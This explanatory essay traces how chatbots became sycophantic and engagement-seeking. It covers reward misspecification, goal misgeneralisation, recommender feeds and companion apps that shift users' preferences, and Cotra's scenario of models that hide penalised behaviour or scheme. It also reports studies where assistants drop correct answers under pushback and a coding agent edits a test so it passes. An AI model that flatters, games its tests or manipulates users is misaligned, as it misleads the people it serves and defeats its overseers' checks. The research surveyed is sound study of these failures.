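# How chatbots came to harm users in ways their developers did not intend, and what this shows about controlling more capable AI

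## How a chatbot comes to behave in ways its developers did not want

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. They belong to a wider family of general-purpose AI systems, which almost a billion people now use in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Chatbots have harmed some of those people by praising bad plans, confirming false beliefs and encouraging them to depend on the program. Researchers call the flattering part of this behaviour sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Sometimes a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's false belief over a long exchange, producing a delusional spiral.

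OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has written rules against such behaviour. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a published description of how its models should behave, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section against language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI also acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that the models in use do not yet fully match it.

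People who treat these cases as a warning about AI make three claims, often together: that the developers did not want the behaviour, that their own training and release decisions produced it, and that it is evidence about whether developers will be able to control far more capable systems. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used such cases in a 2026 talk to argue for stopping the development of superintelligence (The Tech, *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

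Each claim can fail without the others. If a company knew that its product would flatter people and sold it because flattery sells, then the company chose that behaviour, and the case is about business motives. If users coaxed a chatbot into behaviour that training had never favoured, then training is unlikely to be the cause. And even if training did produce something that nobody wanted, developers may build and test later systems so differently that the lesson does not apply to them. The last claim concerns controllability, meaning the developers' ability to predict, detect, correct and stop a system's unwanted behaviour. A company may have some of these abilities and lack others. For example, it may fail to predict a fault and still correct it within days.

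### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot's answers come from a neural network, a very large set of connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers choose the training examples and the objective, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. For each example, it compares the network's output with the objective, then changes the weights so that later outputs meet the objective better. Developers do not write the rules that produce the answers, so if a chatbot flatters users, there is no line of code for flattery that they could delete.

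Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of data, usually from the internet, and learns to predict some of it from the rest. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The result is a "base model", which has general background knowledge and capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A base model continues text rather than answering people. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. When the prompt was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with more questions, including one about how to get away with murder.

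Fine-tuning turns the base model into one that answers prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Staff first train the base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, so that it learns to produce similar ones. They then use reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to a prompt, the training process rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is called the reward signal, and it is the number the training process uses to measure how good a response was.

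That number can come from several sources. A program can check the answer to a sum, but a person has to judge a letter of condolence. People are slow, so developers often train a reward model on human judgements to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training that makes a model more likely to give answers that people or a reward model rate highly. The judgements may come from paid annotators or from the product's users, who click thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer, and it writes that their relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour.

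In May 2025, OpenAI described the tests it ran on a new model before deciding whether to launch it. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Expert testers talked with the model to get a feel for it, which staff called "vibe checks". Safety tests looked mostly at direct harm by malicious users, with some attention to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns.

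Developers repeat this process as they update a model. In its first year in ChatGPT, GPT-4o went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with a new round of fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use.

### Five places where an intention can be lost

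To get the behavior they want from a chatbot, developers write instructions, decide what to measure and what to reward, train the model with that reward, and choose a version to release. Their intention can be lost at any of these steps, including when the model learns something else from the reward. The companies in the examples below are invented.

A chatbot can behave in ways its developers did not want because their written instructions left out part of what they wanted. For example, a company might want a health chatbot that is kind but also speaks up, and instruct its training staff only to make it "supportive". When a man tells the chatbot that he feels fine and has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets, it congratulates him on taking charge of his health.

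Sycophancy is hard to write a rule about, because a good assistant adapts to its user in many harmless ways, such as using simpler words with a child. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds the border between sycophancy and personalisation unclear. OpenAI separates the two partly by saying that the facts should stay the same however the user phrases an objective question. For matters of taste, the company relies on worked examples. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. The assistant may praise the poem only if it also mentions the pattern.

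Another difficulty is that developers cannot directly measure whether a user is better off, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Suppose a company wants its tutoring chatbot to teach children fractions, and it counts how many children open the app again the next day. It is then measuring engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product, as measured by clicks, session length or the rate of return. Children return more often when the chatbot does their homework than when it gives them hints, so the count rises while the children still cannot add a half to a third. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

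A figure on a manager's dashboard does not change the model, but a figure used in the training reward does. Reward misspecification is a failure in which the reward itself favours behaviour the developer does not want. Suppose lawyers mark a legal chatbot's answers for accuracy and customers mark them for friendliness, both from 0 to 1, and the company adds the marks together but counts friendliness three times. A curt, correct answer with 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for friendliness totals 1.6, while a warm, wrong answer with 0 and 0.9 totals 2.7. Training will therefore make warm, wrong answers more common, even if every mark is honest.

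Reward hacking means exploiting such a fault to earn a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Soares's example, in The Tech's report, is a coding program that is told to fix code that fails a test and instead changes the test. Flattery can work the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes sycophancy as a dependable way to earn a high reward whether or not the answer is accurate or useful.

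A model can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. For example, a company might train a medical chatbot on conversations with worried people who all happen to have minor complaints. Doctors give high marks to calm, reassuring answers, which are correct for those patients. The chatbot might then reassure a woman who writes in with crushing chest pain. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a goal that fits the training cases but leads it to act wrongly in new situations.

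Shah and colleagues found a clear case of goal misgeneralisation in a three-dimensional game. The program playing it, called the agent, earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and lost reward for a wrong visit. During training, a partner program that always knew the order often led the way, but the agent was never rewarded for the following itself. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always went wrong. The agent followed it round the course, steering past the obstacles and collecting one penalty after another, even though its input included its past rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They do not count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skill had failed. Their definition of a "goal" requires only that the behaviour fit some aim, not that the model represent the aim internally or desire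 it.

Release is the last of the five. A company might have two finished versions of a writing coach, one that points out which paragraphs to cut and one that mostly praises the writing. If the second gets more thumbs up in a week-long A/B test, the company may release it to everyone, even though training also produced a version that behaved as intended. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a partly similar case. OpenAI launched it based on good A/B test results, although some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off.

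Researchers usually divide the process into fewer steps. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers wish for), the design objective (what they build into training) and the revealed objective (what best describes the resulting behaviour). Losses in writing, measuring and rewarding all fall between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralisation falls between the design and revealed objectives. This scheme describes how one model comes about, so it leaves out release, when a company picks among several. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also omits release decisions when it explains why the company's models depart from its rules. It lists training that lags behind new rules, training that accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, situations that training never covered, and models that give the right outputs in training for unintended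 reasons.

### One flattering answer with two possible causes

A man pastes his business plan for a coffee van into a chatbot and says he will hand in his notice on Friday. The plan counts the weekend takings twice, but the chatbot calls it brilliant, praises its costing as careful and wishes him luck.

The reward may have been misspecified. If the raters in training liked encouragement, they would have picked a warm reply to a weak plan over a frank one, and training would have made warm replies more common.

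Or perhaps the raters preferred the frank reply whenever they saw a weak plan, but they rarely saw one because the plans in the training data came from business-school competitions and were nearly all good. A model that had learned to praise plans would then score almost as well as one that had learned to assess them. In that case the goal misgeneralised, though the man with the coffee van would get the same reply either way.

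Developers can use the training scores to tell the two explanations apart, which the transcript alone does not allow. They can write a flattering reply and a frank reply to the coffee-van plan, then score both with the method used in training. If the flattering reply scores higher, the reward is at fault. If the frank reply scores higher and the model flatters anyway, the evidence points to misgeneralisation.

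Another check is to add several thousand weak plans to the training data and retrain with the same scoring. If the reward is sound, flattery should fall. Shah and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simple game about gathering apples and picking up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step games met stretches without monsters during training and learned to stop. If the reward is bad, the extra plans should increase flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that harder optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the base model's high-scoring answers.

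The cause is harder to identify in real cases. InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI fine-tuned from GPT-3 to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered the question about the grocery store with detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspected misgeneralisation. If nearly all the training questions were innocent, a model that always gave an informative answer would have received top ratings. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have preferred the shoplifting advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed on such questions. Shah and colleagues did not settle on an explanation.

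A reward model is also trained, so it too can generalise badly. The human raters may favour frankness, but a reward model trained on few examples of weak plans may give flattery the higher score. The chatbot then trains on a wrong reward even though no person gave a wrong rating. The coffee-van test therefore needs to be run twice, once with the raters and once with the reward model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, when developers specify the goal imperfectly and what the model learns from it also generalises badly.

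The right fix depends on the cause. More varied training data will not help if the scoring favours flattery, and better scoring does little for a situation that never comes up in training. The cause also affects how easily developers can control a chatbot. They can catch a misspecified reward before release by scoring a few flattering answers, if somebody thinks to do so. Goal misgeneralisation may leave the training scores looking normal and appear only when someone tries a situation that training left out. Shah and colleagues call anticipating all such situations a core difficulty. Outsiders have less evidence in either case, because they can read the transcripts but the company holds the scores. Developers also have incentives to keep important information proprietary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

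## Systems trained to hold attention: news feeds and companion apps, to 2023

Years before ChatGPT, social media companies were training recommender systems on their users' reactions. These programs choose which posts, videos or articles each user sees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called such feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs" in a tweet quoted by the newsletter jasmi.news. A misaligned AI is one that doesn't behave as people want it to. Researchers have since measured a gap between the posts a feed selects and the posts users say they want. They have had more trouble showing that feeds change what people want.

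### How a feed learns what to show

A recommender system learns to predict reactions from records of what it showed each user and what the user did next. When someone opens the app, the system predicts how they would react to each available post and puts the posts with the best predicted reactions at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

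The company also decides how much each reaction counts. Twitter, now called X, has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like", as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27. A photo of a friend's baby has a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57. A post insulting the user's home town has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 1.35 = 1.37. The insult ranks above the photo, even if the user would reply only to complain.

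### Serving the user or changing the user

A recommender trained on immediate reactions is not rewarded for what a user does next month. Some companies, including YouTube and Meta, have also worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which can maximise engagement over many visits. This training can favour recommendations that draw a weaker reaction at first but lead to more engagement later.

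Suppose a man watches ten minutes of gardening videos a day. If his feed showed him angry political clips instead, he would watch only eight minutes a day at first, but after ten days he would be hooked and watch twenty minutes a day. Over thirty days, he would watch 300 minutes of gardening or 480 minutes of politics. A system that maximises each day's viewing on its own would keep showing him gardening, while one that maximises the month's total would show him politics, and his interests would have changed by the end of the month.

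Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that systems trained over a long horizon have a direct incentive to manipulate users by shifting their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A preference may be easier to satisfy because more content exists for it, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Ordinary engagement measures don't capture such a shift, so a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

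"Incentive" here means only that a behaviour would raise the system's score. The system need not understand its effects on people.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training only on immediate results can fail as a safeguard. They built a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round. Always defecting therefore averages minus half a point per round, and always cooperating averages zero. They rewarded the program only for the current round, so it should have learned to defect, and with the basic training method it almost always did.

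They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the reward for each round did not change. The researchers attribute this to selection, because copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, scored well and survived. A company may do something similar when it trains several versions of a product on immediate reactions and keeps the one that brings the most users back a month later.

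Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training in a simulated news service, where showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. This training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate. Because the researchers built the drift into their simulation, the result is not evidence that real readers change in this way. It does show that changing the training method can increase the drift even when the measure of success is left unchanged. As a remedy, the researchers kept moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

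Carroll and colleagues ran a simulation in which users with certain tastes chose more predictably and so were easier to engage. They compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained for engagement over the whole series of visits. The long-horizon recommender earned more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, by moving users to tastes it could satisfy. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start, the long-horizon recommender got about zero (-0.08), while the other got 1.99.

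Carroll and colleagues then changed the training objective so that recommendations also had to suit users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, to 5.28, while the score based on users' original tastes rose to 6.21. The users were simulated, and the researchers had chosen a setting where manipulating users would raise engagement. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

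### How a proxy can help at first and then do harm

Engagement can also rise at a user's expense even if her tastes don't change, by crowding out other things she values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this is bound to happen.

In a simplified example, a woman spends 100 minutes a day on an app, with *a* minutes on videos and *b* on messages to friends, so *a* + *b* = 100. She values both, but each extra minute of either is worth less to her than the one before. The true value of her time is √*a* + √*b*. The company counts only the videos, so its proxy for this value is √*a*.

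| Minutes of video (*a*) | Minutes of messages (*b*) | Proxy (√*a*) | True value (√*a* + √*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 5.48 | 13.84 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 70 | 30 | 8.37 | 13.84 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

She starts at 30 minutes of video. Up to 50 minutes, the proxy and the true value rise together, so a company that surveyed her during this period would conclude that its measure works. After that the true value falls, and at 70 minutes it is back to its starting level. The damage per minute is greatest at the end, when replacing her last minute of messages with video raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the true value by 0.95. The company's own figures would not show this decline, because the proxy keeps rising throughout.

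Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is more general. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. An AI system maximises a fixed proxy that leaves out at least one attribute. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level, which in the example is zero minutes of messages.

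How bad this is depends on how low the missing attribute can go. The woman never falls below 10, since she cannot send fewer than zero messages. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that, under two further assumptions, the loss can exceed any limit. First, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any given level of value, the achievable states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

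"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers can include only two of the four in the objective the system optimises. Whichever two they choose, optimising them for long enough leaves the total value lower than at the start.

The proof assumes that nobody corrects the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they update the objective often enough, provided the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast they react and does not waste resources. A company that also tracked the woman's messages could stop at 50 minutes, but it would have to know that messages mattered and measure them even though they were not part of its proxy.

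### What Twitter's ranking selected

The theory does not establish how far any real feed has gone past the point where engagement and value diverge. Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's feed in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This second list was the comparison because it already reflected people's choices about whom to follow. If the ranked feed was angrier than the chronological one, a user's taste for angry accounts could not fully explain the difference.

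Participants rated both sets of tweets, shuffled together. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and for political tweets, how partisan the author was and how hostile to the other side. For every tweet, they also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

In a 2023 preprint, Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, measured against the variation among the chronological tweets. Partisanship and hostility to the other side each rose by 0.24, anxiety by 0.23 and sadness by 0.22. The ranked tweets also left people feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety alike, although the researchers had expected the ranked feed to improve their mood, since platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back.

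Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The algorithm therefore appears to have held people's attention without giving them more of the political content they said they wanted. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that participants said they valued most. It was less angry, partisan and hostile, though it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their views.

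Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap in late 2024 among 715 American users of X. They compared the values people said they held, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Posts the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with their values, at -0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study, the promoted posts matched Republicans' values very slightly.

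People's own behaviour may explain part of the mismatch. Their likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Someone who replies to a post that offends them may therefore be shown more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people to analyse, and they say this explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

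These audits assume that people answer truthfully. Economists often trust what people do over what they say, partly because survey respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. A person might enjoy political quarrels and be embarrassed to admit it.

Even if people answered honestly, the audits measured what the algorithm selected, not whether it changed anyone's preferences. Someone who feels worse about political opponents after reading a tweet may not feel that way for long. YouTube is a reason for caution, because later studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme videos through outside links or their own subscriptions, rather than being led there step by step by recommendations, as critics had long suspected. To show that a feed changes preferences, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different feeds and follow them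 long enough to see whether the change lasts.

### Companion apps

A companion chatbot writes new replies for one user, so a reward for engagement can influence every sentence in those replies, whereas a news feed can only choose among posts that already exist.

OpenAI's staff were discussing the risks of companion apps before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, outside developers could already build products on the company's language model, and one of these was Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many people fell in love with their Replika companions, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Steven Adler, then a safety and policy researcher at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

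Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI (and is not the Krueger of the 2020 experiments), tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let the Replika app use the company's technology. Some thought it too risky, and others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

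Krueger told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She said this in hindsight, but the memos and her tests date from the time. They show that OpenAI's staff knew people could come to depend on a chatbot, but not that rewarding engagement caused the dependence. Replika boomed during the pandemic, when isolated people might have grown attached to any program that answered them kindly.

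Chai Research, which runs another companion app, did use engagement as a reward, and it published the results. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained an existing language model further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then used the behaviour of the app's users to score its replies, instead of paying people to rank them.

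If the user kept writing after a reply, the reply counted as engaging. The last reply before the user left, or in some versions the last few, counted as not engaging. The researchers also tried marking down any reply that the user had asked the chatbot to regenerate. They used millions of these labelled replies to train a reward model to predict how engaging a new reply would be.

If a user writes at midnight that she ought to go to sleep, a reply that wishes her good night counts as a failure because it will probably end the conversation. Hinting at a secret instead counts as a success if she stays up to ask about it.

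The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot's own weights stayed the same, so this was selection among its replies and not reinforcement learning, which the researchers described as a later step. They ran A/B tests of the chatbot with and without the reward model. One test followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models, with these changes relative to having none:

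| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 of every 1,000 new users stayed when the chatbot had no reward model, about 130 would stay with the best one. In a separate test, a reward model trained on 12 million replies lengthened conversations by about 51 per cent. That is the largest increase in the paper's tables, although the abstract gives a figure of up to 70 per cent.

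Conversation length and retention both measure engagement, but the reward model that predicted whether the user would keep writing produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Users' ratings were a less effective target in this app. Users gave the top mark of four stars to 84 per cent of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

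Irvine and colleagues set out to get longer conversations and more returning users. They describe engagement and entertainment as the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, and they assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They did not test whether users felt less lonely, lost sleep or saw less of their friends. Someone who opens the app on the thirtieth day may be enjoying it or may be unable to stop, and both count as successes when measured by retention.

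## Human approval as a training target, 2021 to 2024

Chai Research scored its chatbot's replies by whether users kept writing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta trained their general assistants on human approval, often by asking annotators which of two answers was better. Approval seems a safer proxy than conversation length because somebody has read the answer and judged it, although people sometimes approve of wrong answers. More than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, one researcher described what might result from rewarding a model for human approval.

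### Cotra's prediction

Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (September 2021) asked readers to imagine that they are eight years old and have inherited a trillion-dollar company. The child has to hire an adult to run it, but has no references and can only interview the candidates or watch them work. Some candidates, the Saints, want what is best for the child. The Sycophants will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and the Schemers want the company for their own ends, but candidates of all three kinds could do well in the interview.

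The child stands for a developer training a model more capable than any person, and the interview stands for the training. A network can score well in training without having learned what its developer intended. Cotra gives the example of a network trained to recognise an invented object from pictures in which the object is always red. The network will probably learn the colour rather than the shape, and it will still get a perfect score on those pictures. Likewise, a model that aims to please people will score as well as one that aims to help them when the people judging are right, and higher when they are wrong.

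A model that gives financial advice, for example, might earn approval when its customers seem to be making money, and so learn to put their savings into Ponzi schemes. A model that writes news might make up shocking stories to attract readers, and fake videos to support them. If the developers found out and penalised the behaviour, the model might stop, or it might learn to hide what it was doing. Cotra thought developers might not be able to tell which had happened.

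She also gave other people's reasons for being more hopeful. Advanced models might have no long-term goals and behave more like tools. Training might produce an honest model more easily than any other kind, so rewarding honesty on questions people can check would also lead to honest answers on questions they can't. Developers might reward models for reporting each other's misconduct, or solve the problem on weaker systems first. She wrote that most people's arguments relied heavily on intuitions that are hard to put into words.

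The weak form of the prediction is that rewarding approval makes a model too agreeable. The strong form is that the model pursues approval "single-mindedly", however much this harms its users. Researchers could test the weak form on the chatbots of the time. The strong form is harder to test, although later experiments have looked at whether sycophancy can lead to worse behavior.

### What assistants did when users were wrong

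*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) was an early test for sycophancy. It used multiple-choice questions in which a user first introduces himself and reveals his views on politics, philosophy or AI research. Large models tended to choose the answer that fitted the user's views. But according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found this tendency in models that had only been pretrained, and RLHF neither increased nor removed it. That doesn't fit the idea that training on human approval causes sycophancy, since pretraining doesn't involve human approval. In 2023, however, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist repeated the questions about AI research on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

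Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on more ordinary requests. They asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, and sometimes added that the user liked or disliked it. The comments became more positive or more negative to match, although the text was the same. In other prompts, the researchers attributed famous poems to the wrong poet. Assistants that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" would still discuss it as a poem by Sylvia Plath if the user said it was hers.

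In another test, the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when challenged it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy, by up to 27 per cent in Llama 2 and least in GPT-4.

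All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues could not compare them with similar assistants that had not. Yao and colleagues later made a comparison of this kind, using 13 versions of models from five open families, saved at different stages of training. In the first of two kinds of test, they added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. Base models already moved towards the suggested answer, and they moved further when it was credited to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training often widened these differences, and it kept their direction in 196 of 200 comparisons.

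In the second test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason. Base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every version with further training gave them up more often than its base model did. The habit that Perez and colleagues measured therefore comes from learning to predict text, while giving way to an objection, which Sharma and colleagues also measured, comes from later training.

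However, later training involves more than approval. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most often right after learning from example answers, and training on preferences then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, every stage made it worse. Most of the models were small, and all answered with a single letter without reasoning first, so the pattern may differ in the assistants of 2026.

Yao and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual measure of sycophancy, which is how often a model changes its answer. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs its preference for its original answer. Suppose a model prefers the correct answer by 1 unit, and a user's suggestion shifts it 2 units toward the wrong one, so it changes its answer. If further training raises the preference to 3 units, the model will keep its answer and look less sycophantic, although the suggestion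 still shifts it by 2 units. A stronger preference for a wrong answer would likewise make the model keep it when the user suggests the right one.

Sycophancy may also be several behaviours that look alike. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three supposed modes of it in 948 situations with social pressure. A classifier given only the answers identified the mode 57.8 per cent of the time, but the modes could be separated perfectly using the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onwards. A fix for one mode might therefore leave the others in place. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* points out that researchers have not measured whether people perceive models' answers as sycophantic.

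### What raters preferred

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the ratings themselves. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, in which a person had marked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled the pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the person's choice from these labels:

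P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they do not differ. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

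No single feature of an answer had much effect on whether people preferred it; the strongest raised the chance from 50 to about 56 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always at the top. People also favoured truthful answers, so the ratings rewarded both agreement and truth, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

To study that conflict, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies to a user who believed them. Some replies agreed with the user, and the researchers selected the most persuasive of thousands of attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these false replies above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd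 workers also favoured the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers could not look anything up, and the misconception was someone else's, so the false reply did not flatter them. Those who chose it had probably found it convincing or already believed the misconception.

Training on such preferences had mixed effects. During the reinforcement learning for Claude 2, the assistant increasingly slanted its comments to suit the user and repeated more of the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers contained fewer of the user's mistakes and followed fewer wrong suggestions. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which is consistent with what Yao and colleagues found three years later. Sharma and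 colleagues concluded that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it during training, and that this one had not.

### How a small preference becomes a near certainty

A preference of 56 to 44 sounds too weak to matter, but reward training can enlarge it. Developers usually want the model to earn a high reward while staying fairly close to the original model, and they set the balance with a number, β. Training then maximises

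average reward − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the original's. A small β makes drifting cheap. For any prompt, the best possible solution follows a simple rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 1.

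Suppose a user writes that bats are blind. The original model is equally likely to agree or to correct her, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.1) = exp(5), which is about 148. The odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 148 to 1, so the model now agrees 99.3 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Factor exp(0.5/β) | Chance that the model agrees |
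|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | 148.4 | 99.3% |

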